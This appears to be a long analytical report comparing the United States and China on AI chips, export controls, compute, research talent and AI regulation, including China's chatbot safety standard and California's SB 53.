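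Huawei's software isn't yet good enough to make training AI models on its chips routine. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek delayed a model that year after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since reportedly trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible.

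Huawei uses its chips at a large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the centre has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Sixteen times, fifty times and two-thirds

According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China and produces about 50 times as much. The first figure covers the chips each country has accumulated and the second covers new production, so both can be right. 80,000 Hours also projects that about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027.

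The 16-fold ratio compares countries, not laboratories, and is close to what estimates of ownership imply. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%. But Chinese companies can also use chips they don't own. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and puts China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about an eighth of the world total.

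Estimates of chip production also depend on what analysts count. David Feith's piece for the Hudson Institute cites figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that put American output in 2026 at 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000. The American figure covers all chips that American companies design, including those TSMC makes for them.

| Comparison | United States | China | Ratio |
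|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute owned, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips | About 14 |
| Where AI compute has ended up since 2022 (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*) | 72% | About 10%, including Chinese-made chips | About 7 |
| Output in 2026, in B300-equivalents (Institute for Progress, cited by Feith) | 6.89 million | 62,000 to 160,000 (Huawei) | 43 to 111 |
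| Output in 2026, in H100-equivalents (Epoch AI) | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | About 26 |
| The same, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM (Epoch AI) | 23 million (Nvidia) | Not given separately | Nearly 200 |

The fiftyfold figure is within the Institute for Progress's range. Epoch's ratio of 26 is lower partly because it excludes other American designs, such as Google's, whose shipments reached two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. It also excludes Huawei's Chinese competitors, including Cambricon, which planned to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026.

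None of these ratios measures how much compute a single project could have. Epoch estimates that xAI had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's whole supply is about four times that, so the Chinese government could in principle give one laboratory more compute than xAI, a leading American competitor, had then, if it were willing to take chips from every other user. In practice, the chips are of many kinds and spread across many places, some of them abroad, and Beijing has shown no sign of pooling them.

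### How American chips reach Chinese developers

Some of the chips arrive legally. Between 2024 and April 2025, Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the controls. Together, these chips had the computing power of only about 220,000 H100s. The US government then restricted the H20 and lifted the restriction in July, but the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying it.

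The more powerful H200 followed a similar course. On 15 January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licences for the H200 and began to consider applications case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions including proof of sufficient US supply and third-party testing in the United States. Beijing still limited imports. Washington let buyers use their H200s only inside China, while Beijing wanted companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data-centre market.

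Chinese companies have also turned to graphics cards for gaming and design, which fall just under the export limits. According to 80,000 Hours, they bought more than a million of them for AI work in 2026. That is a large number compared with Huawei's 1.5 million Ascend chips, but cards vary too much in power to tell from the count alone how much compute they add.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. This figure combines two estimates. One starts with chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate customers, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each seems to sell. The 90% range is wide, from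 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.

The largest alleged smuggling case involves $2.5 billion worth of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Under American pressure, Malaysia began to require export permits, and China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. Smugglers may have found other routes, but the fall suggests that enforcement can work.

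Renting is the biggest route to foreign chips for Chinese developers, according to 80,000 Hours. A developer can use a chip over the internet without importing it, and until November 2026 American rules generally allowed this. Tencent rents from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented chips are in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers carried their training data to Malaysia in suitcases full of hard drives, because sending it online could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

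Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) traces this opportunity to May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce Joe Biden's rule on worldwide access to AI chips. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, told exporters that they still needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS (2026) said this requirement was older than Biden's rule.

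### The curbs on renting

On 19 November 2026 a new US rule made it much harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad. Data centres outside the United States need a licence to provide them with more computing power than roughly 750 H100s. The 300 servers in Malaysia would probably have exceeded that threshold, since such servers usually hold eight chips each. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. Data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

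A week later Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that Zhipu was late with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Zhipu had planned to release the model, which has about three trillion parameters, in November. One source said the new rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size.

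The rule can't have caused much of the delay, because it had been in force for only a week. The same source blamed the delay partly on American companies' improved defences against distillation. Chan told VOA that these defences affect post-training and so cause trouble sooner, while a loss of rented chips would mainly hurt the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. If he is right, most of the rule's effect will show up in 2027.

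Moonshot is more exposed than Zhipu because it prefers to rent its computing power abroad. If it loses all of that access, it expects to take a year or more between major releases instead of six months, Reuters' source said, which could delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. The company has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's chips in Indonesia and is looking for more capacity in Europe. Licences, evasion or a change of policy in Washington could reduce the damage. 80,000 Hours published its two-thirds forecast before the rule, so the American share may now turn out lower, though losing American chips would reduce China's total computing power without expanding its own chip industry.

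Chinese developers will have to train more on Huawei's chips in any case. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on this, which gives them a head start over Moonshot.

### Capital spending

Money is a constraint too. Alibaba's three-year spending plan comes to about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times the $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford's AI Index, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The investment figures leave out state money, so they overstate the difference in total funding.

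American companies also earn more from AI and can spend that income on chips. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

A Chinese company that buys domestic chips also gets less computing speed for its money. Epoch assumes a price of about $20,000 for the better version of Huawei's Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 is 3.4 times as fast per dollar, but the two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei's chip is therefore better value for generating a chatbot's answers, which depends heavily on memory, than for work that depends on raw calculation.

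Beijing could end the shortage of money fairly quickly if it paid for everything, but it still couldn't buy chips that nobody can make in China and nobody will license for export.

### Does China's electricity make up for its chips?

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that electricity is useless for AI without chips to run on it. This is her main objection to the view that China will pull ahead once American AI data centres, which use a great deal of electricity, run short of power. She also objects that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that the country generates less per person than the United States.

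A rough calculation supports her. If each of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Huawei makes in 2026 uses two kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, together they would need three gigawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. China could easily supply that, and generating more electricity wouldn't increase the number of chips it has.

Cheap power helps China in a smaller way. Huawei's large systems use more electricity than American ones for the same work, and a country with plenty of power can tolerate the waste. Electricity could also become decisive if American companies had more chips than they could power. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects the United States to find enough power in 2027 and 2028, but accepts that China's energy advantage would count for more if the decisive advances came in the 2030s.

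### Have the export controls backfired?

Critics argue that the controls have failed to stop Chinese AI and have helped create a Chinese chip industry. The August 2025 Hindustan Times opinion piece *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy* points to Zhipu, which released a competitive model, GLM-4.5, about six months after Washington put it on a trade blacklist. The article emphasises that the model runs on only eight H20 chips, which is a sign of efficiency but doesn't show how many chips Zhipu needed to train it.

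The argument about industry is stronger. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese chips had 41%. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* puts deliveries by Chinese chip makers at 1.65 million. The controls gave these companies customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. They also pushed Chinese laboratories to work closely with Huawei, which can use what the laboratories learn to improve its software. Nvidia became dominant partly by working the same way with American laboratories. This growth is why Chan worries about the controls' long-term effect.

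Defenders of the controls can reply that China wanted its own chip industry anyway. In 2014, years before the main controls, Beijing announced that it aimed to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. In 2026 it discouraged H200 imports that Washington had approved. A larger share of the Chinese market for Chinese chip makers also doesn't mean China has enough chips. Worldwide, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so a chip maker that doubles its output every year still falls further behind.

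Selling China more advanced chips would also hurt American developers, because American companies would probably have bought every chip that goes to China. CNAS (2026) points out that American developers can't get enough chips, and Amazon says it won't be able to meet demand for computing power in 2026 or 2027.

The evidence so far favours the defenders' view of the near term. Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them, and the leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained of shortages. The critics' claim about the long term is harder to test, because nobody can observe how quickly Huawei would have improved if Nvidia had competed freely in China.

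### What China would have to produce by 2028

Epoch expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce just under one million, about 1% as much.

China's own industry is catching up with Nvidia, but from a very low base. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028. Huawei's 2026 share of almost 4% isn't comparable with the 2028 figure, because it includes chips with foreign or slower memory and the 2028 figure doesn't.

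Huawei would need to make about ten million H100-equivalents in 2028 to produce a tenth as much compute as Nvidia, and about 50 million to produce half as much. Ten million is already more than ten times Epoch's forecast for Huawei. Including other Chinese chip makers wouldn't change the comparison much. Epoch assumes that they get 35% of CXMT's HBM in 2028, which would let them produce roughly half as much compute as Huawei if they used the memory as well as Huawei does.

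More memory alone wouldn't let Huawei match Nvidia. In 2028 Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and get about nine times as much computing speed out of each gigabyte, so even with equal memory Huawei would produce only about a ninth as much compute. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese factories, it could reach 11 million H100-equivalents, but the memory would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

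Epoch's forecast could be too low if Huawei keeps making large numbers of chips with slower memory, or if researchers find methods that need less memory bandwidth, though such methods would also help Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions: even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

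The forecasts become less certain after 2028. With optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch's rough estimate for Huawei in 2030 is 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. Huawei also plans to stack processors to fit more transistors into the same area without EUV machines. It is trying the technique on phone chips first and doesn't expect to use it in an Ascend until 2030. Nvidia plans to stack processors from 2028, using a much more advanced manufacturing process.

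## Research output and talent

A country can partly make up for a shortage of chips with better methods, which come from researchers. China publishes more AI research than any other country and educates more of the field's leading researchers. American companies still release more of the most important models, and they employ many of the researchers educated in China.

### What China leads in

The figures in this table come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

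| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of citations to AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the year's 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Share of citations to AI patents, 2010 to 2024 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 35 | 59 |

China's share of papers looks small partly because Stanford HAI couldn't assign 39% of them to any country. Among the papers it could assign, China's share is about 29% and America's is about 12%. The count covers only English-language publications, so it also omits research published in Chinese.

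Digital Science, a company that sells research data, found that China published as many AI papers in 2024 as the United States, Britain and the European Union combined, Ellis reported in *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025). Stanford HAI's figures are similar, with China's share nearly equal to those of the United States and Europe combined. But Digital Science gives China over 40% of the world's citations, about twice Stanford HAI's figure. This may be partly because Digital Science counts far fewer papers as AI research, about 60,000 in 2024 compared with Stanford HAI's 258,000.

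The United States still has slightly more of the most-cited papers than China, but its count fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while China's rose from 33 to 41. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both. Tsinghua University had more authors on accepted papers than any other institution at NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's top conferences. Google was second, followed by two more Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

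Stanford HAI's count of notable models comes from Epoch AI, whose staff pick models that advanced the state of the art, were historically significant or attracted many citations. The first edition of Stanford HAI's chapter *Research and Development* (2026) listed 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025. Epoch AI later added more, which raised the totals to 59 and 35 but left the ratio at about five to three. The count doesn't rank models by ability, though. Alibaba had 11 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic had seven, but of the two, only Anthropic has set records on Epoch's capability index.

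### Why papers are a poor guide to frontier models

Academics produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, while industry built over 90% of the notable models of 2025. Companies working without outside partners wrote 19 of the 100 most cited AI papers from 2022 but only six of those from 2024. Secrecy is probably one reason for the drop. The developers of 81 of the 102 notable models of 2025 did not release their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how many parameters some of their largest models have.

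This secrecy distorts the comparison between countries. If OpenAI and DeepSeek both discover the same better training method but only DeepSeek publishes it, China's total of papers and citations goes up and America's doesn't.

Much AI research also has little to do with frontier models. Only about 34,000 of the 258,000 publications in 2024 were about generative AI, the category that includes chatbots. More than three times as many were about computer vision, which matters more for cameras and robots than for a model that writes software.

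Patents are an even worse guide. Many cover narrow applications, such as a Chinese method for dividing computing resources among a data centre's services. Chinese applicants file fewer than 10% of their patents abroad, so most have had to satisfy only Chinese examiners, according to *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG. Ten years after publication, about 44% of Chinese AI patents have no citations from later patents, compared with 19% of American ones.

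Citations are biased too, because inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country. American filings often cite Chinese patents, but Chinese filings rarely cite American ones, so much of America's lead in patent citations probably comes from Americans citing one another. Citations to papers may favour China in the same way, since a country with more authors has more people to cite its work, but Stanford HAI documents the bias only for patents.

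### Chinese ideas that other developers use

Some Chinese research has clearly mattered at the frontier. The best-known ideas come from DeepSeek, and they all save computing power or memory.

One DeepSeek technique, "multi-head latent attention," reduces the memory a model needs during a conversation. While a chatbot writes an answer, it stores a set of numbers for every earlier fragment of text so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. In a long conversation, these numbers can fill much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's technique compresses the numbers for each fragment into a much shorter list, so the same chip can serve more users or handle longer documents.

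DeepSeek also improved the mixture-of-experts design, which Google researchers had developed years earlier. It divided the network into many more, smaller experts and kept at least one switched on for every fragment of text. The small experts can specialise more narrowly, and the shared one learns what the others would otherwise each have to learn. DeepSeek's R1 has about 670 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them at a time.

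DeepSeek's third idea is a cheaper form of reinforcement learning, called group relative policy optimisation. Developers had usually trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the score that an answer should get. Training then rewarded answers that beat the prediction. DeepSeek dropped the second network. Its model answers the same question several times, and training compares each answer's score with the average for the group:

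A = (r − m) / s

Here *r* is the answer's score, *m* is the group's average score and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely.

Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and solves it twice, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so *A* is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, they get the same score, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

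DeepSeek used this method to train R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, and published the recipe. OpenAI had already released the first such model, o1, without explaining how to build one. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though it calls its figure for o1 speculative. Other developers soon adopted DeepSeek's method. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used a version of it to train its Olmo 3 models.

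A steady flow of such ideas could in principle put China ahead. Researchers with few chips have more reason to look for savings, and they can gamble on unusual designs because they lose less when a training run fails. But Epoch and Anthropic both expect laboratories with more compute to find more of the important methods. Google and OpenAI developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer, the network design that nearly all such models use. Some methods also save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, which favours laboratories that can afford them.

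Chinese laboratories still have to run expensive experiments, even when they learn from American results. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

### Where top researchers train and work

Studies of AI talent often look at who publishes at NeurIPS and treat the country of an author's first degree as the country of origin. Sheehan and Zhuang report in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) that 29% of these authors were of Chinese origin in 2019, and that 56% of that group were studying or working in the United States. By 2022 nearly half were of Chinese origin. The share of authors at Chinese institutions had risen from 11% to 28%, while the share at American ones had fallen from 59% to 42%.

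More of these researchers now stay in China. In 2019, 37% of the Chinese-origin authors were at Chinese institutions. By 2025, nearly 70% of researchers with Chinese first degrees were still in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, though the two counts may use different methods. Nine of the ten universities that educated the most authors at the 2025 conference were Chinese.

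American AI depends heavily on researchers who leave China. People of Chinese origin made up 27% of the top researchers at American institutions in 2019 and 38% in 2022, when they slightly outnumbered people of American origin. Qian puts the share at 35.7% in 2025. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which covers the same conference, found that the United States was also by far the leading destination for the top 2% of researchers in 2022.

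Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examined whether these researchers were returning to China. The 2019 study's sample of 675 authors included 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral or postdoctoral researchers.

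That is strong evidence against a mass return, but only for people already established in America by 2019. It can't show how many younger researchers never came.

### Returnees, headcount and pay

The few who do return can have a large effect. Of the ten, two founded start-ups, two took leading roles at large Chinese technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua and took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he wrote widely cited papers with some of the field's most influential researchers. He then returned to China and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Many American start-ups now build on Chinese open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi.

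Yao Shunyu of Tencent is the other returnee people mention most often. He worked at OpenAI and knows how a leading American laboratory operates, which is hard to learn from published papers. But Qian warns against treating a few famous cases as evidence of a general brain drain.

Chinese laboratories are also much smaller. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount, according to Qian. This probably exaggerates the difference in research staff, since a company with far more paying customers needs more people in sales and support. DeepSeek has shown that a small team can produce important ideas.

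Pay is harder to compare. Qian says Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. Epoch AI finds a smaller difference among junior researchers, who earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Both estimates could be right if the gap is much wider for senior researchers, whom American companies will pay very large sums. Access to chips also affects where researchers want to work, because, as Qian points out, those short of chips have less freedom to try new ideas.

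### Could American visa policy reverse the flow?

The stay rate remained high through a difficult period. From 2018, Chinese students faced long delays in renewing their visas, and politicians discussed banning them. Prosecutors charged a series of Chinese researchers, although many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Yet only a tenth of Sheehan and Zhuang's sample left for China in six years. At that rate, it would take almost 40 years for half of them to leave.

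Policy is more likely to influence people who haven't yet moved abroad, because they have less to give up by staying in China. Chinese graduates can also now work on frontier models without emigrating or working in a second language, which was much harder ten years ago.

In September 2025 the US government raised the cost of an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled foreign workers, from a few thousand dollars to $100,000, according to EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration*. OpenAI or Anthropic could easily pay that for a researcher, but a university or a young start-up might not be able to. Many of the researchers who stayed after 2019 now teach at universities.

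Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, including 80% in the last year. The same data shows that the country still gained slightly more researchers than it lost in 2025. These figures are of little use for judging China, because the data leaves out talent there.

Restricting Chinese students would reduce some risks to the United States but worsen its talent problem. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, Simon (2026) accepts that intellectual-property theft and illicit technology transfer are real concerns, and wants tighter controls on sensitive research with military uses. But Simon opposes sweeping restrictions because international talent has increased American research output and helped create technology companies.

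### Strong research and being first

This evidence suggests that Chinese researchers are good enough to build AGI. DeepSeek's methods and China's share of the most-cited papers make Frey's doubts about Chinese invention hard to sustain. Researchers educated in China also do much of the best work in American laboratories, so a lack of ability can't explain why American models are ahead.

Chinese laboratories' best-known ideas have mostly made existing kinds of model cheaper, while American companies have usually introduced the new kinds, which is harder. DeepSeek's R1 was an impressive achievement, but it came after OpenAI's o1. If a laboratory in either country were close to AGI, it might well stop publishing its most important results, so counting papers would be a particularly bad way to tell who was ahead.

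The supply of experienced researchers also changes slowly. A student who chooses Beijing over California for a doctorate starting in 2026 probably won't be an experienced researcher until the early 2030s. If AGI arrives before then, the people who build it will mostly be those already at the leading laboratories, which favours the United States. If AGI takes until the 2040s, China's lead in educating researchers could become one of the best reasons to expect China to build it first, as long as those researchers have enough chips.

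## How Chinese and American rules on AI compare

China has more national rules on AI than the United States, and a Chinese chatbot has to pass more tests, mostly of what it says, before the public can use it. American companies face few federal rules on AI, but the leading ones test their models for dangerous abilities and publish far more of the results than Chinese companies do. Whether China is "looser" therefore depends on the kind of constraint.

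### What a Chinese developer must do before launch

China's main rules for chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Developers must get their training data lawfully, respect copyright, prevent discrimination and uphold "Core Socialist Values". If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any popular chatbot, the developer must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators can suspend a service if the company refuses to correct a violation.

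A national standard in force since 1 November 2025 gives the detail. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation of the standard, lists 31 risks and gives these sample sizes and pass marks:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% free of prohibited content |
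| Training data, by software | 10% of all data | 98% free of prohibited content |
| The model's answers, once by hand and once by software | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

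The last test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything political. The questions the chatbot should answer must include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the developer has to train it to give acceptable answers on these subjects. Developers must also update the question banks monthly and keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated weekly.

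Before collecting data from a website, a developer has to check a sample of its content. If more than 5% is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer can't use the site at all. A strict inspector could use this rule to exclude a foreign newspaper that covers Chinese politics heavily, however useful its other articles were.

The standard is formally a recommendation, but recommended standards become obligations in practice when regulators refer to them in enforcement, according to the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions. DeepSeek, MiniMax and the cloud companies of Alibaba and Huawei helped write it, so it probably doesn't demand much that they consider impossible. CSET still doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

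Eight of the 31 risks are political or concern public order, such as inciting separatism or promoting violence, and nine are kinds of discrimination. Most of the rest are commercial violations and harm to other people's rights. None is specifically about weapons, hacking or a model escaping human control. An answer that explained how to build a bomb might count as promoting terrorism or endangering national security. But a company can pass every test in the table without finding out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a bank's network. CSET (2025), summarizing its translations of Chinese standards, says the standards reflect the leadership's worries about content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

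The 2023 measures also exempt companies and institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. Under these rules, a Chinese laboratory could build AGI and use it in-house without filing anything.

### Ethics review of research

China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethics measures in October 2023 that apply to research in all of science and technology. They are available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). Like ethics rules elsewhere, the measures cover research on people and laboratory animals, but they also cover research without human or animal subjects that might pose a risk to health, the environment or public order. Organisations whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas should set up a review committee, according to the state-run Global Times.

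More specific rules for AI followed. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, nine other regulators and two national associations published a draft in August 2025, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The ministry and nine other agencies issued the final version on 3 April 2026. A translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) describes the procedure:

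1. Before work begins, the head of the project applies to the organisation's ethics committee. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, intended uses and likely risks, with a plan for emergencies.
2. At least five committee members meet and decide within 30 days whether to approve the project, require changes or reject it. They consider, among other things, whether users can control the system and whether it would still work in extreme situations.
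3. If the project is on a government list of sensitive activities, outside experts then review the decision, which can take another 30 days.
4. The committee checks approved projects at least once a year, or every six months if they are on the list, and can suspend or stop them.

The sensitive activities include developing systems that merge people with machines and affect their behaviour or health (Zhu, 2026, *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*). Geopolitechs also lists AI that can mobilise public opinion and AI that makes decisions largely on its own. A frontier model that works as an agent could plausibly count as either.

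On paper, China's ethics rules for AI research are stricter than anything an American laboratory faces at the research stage. American ethics boards mainly review human studies that are federally funded or regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, so training a model on web pages normally doesn't require their approval.

The rules may be much weaker in practice. The committee usually belongs to the company whose project it reviews. The rules apply only to activities that may pose ethical risks, and two committee members can approve a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the document a "trial guideline". The ministry began a pilot scheme only in May 2026, and its aims include writing more than five standards and building a database of cases, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program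 for AI Ethics Review* (2026). A committee at DeepSeek or ByteDance now has the formal power to stop a sensitive project, but it is unlikely to use that power against the company's next flagship model.

### Personal data, labels and artificial companions

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires companies to have a person's consent or another legal basis to use their data. Companies usually need separate consent for sensitive data, such as faces and medical records. Regulators can fine a company up to 5% of its annual revenue. In 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion under this law and two others. The United States relies on state privacy laws and on federal laws for particular fields, such as health care.

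The Chinese state has much more freedom than Chinese companies. A government body doesn't need consent to use personal data for its legal duties, and it doesn't have to tell people if telling them would interfere with those duties. This can benefit makers of facial-recognition systems for the police, as Allison and Schmidt described in 2020, but it does little for companies that train language models.

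China's technical standard for chatbots is strict about personal data. Assessors take at least 4,000 random items of training data and check that the developer has consent, or another legal basis, for any personal information in them. The developer fails if they find a single violation. If one item in 1,000 broke the rule, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one violation. Web pages are full of names, so hardly any developer could pass if consent were the only option. Developers can probably pass by relying on an exception in the privacy law for the reasonable use of information that people have already made public.

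China also requires developers to label AI-generated content. Rules on deepfakes from January 2023 required conspicuous labels, and anyone offering a tool that edits people's faces or voices had to prompt users to get those people's consent. Since 1 September 2025, a mandatory standard has required both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* describes the deepfake rules, along with earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, as real protections within a system of political control. The recommendation rules, for example, require companies to spread "positive energy", a euphemism Xi often uses for censorship. The vague wording also lets officials choose whom to punish.

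China's newest rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover AI that imitates a human personality, such as an artificial friend or romantic partner. A draft from December 2025 would have required companies to remind people to take a break after two hours, and to have an employee take over if a user threatened suicide. ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable their customisable human-like agents before the deadline, the *South China Morning Post* reported. At least in this case, two of China's largest AI companies gave up product features because of a rule. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, also requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

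### American federal and state law

The Trump administration has mostly tried to remove rules on AI. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and that December he signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. On 29 September 2026, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, but no court can enforce the accord.

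The US government can still act forcefully without an AI law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The department cited national security and used its powers over exports. It later placed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model. The interruption to Fable was temporary, and Anthropic has since released further versions. A Chinese company that had passed its security assessment would not expect such a drastic step, though Chinese regulators could also suspend a service.

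The American laws that deal most directly with severe risks come from the states.

**California's SB 53** has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. These include a model helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or evading its developer's control. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

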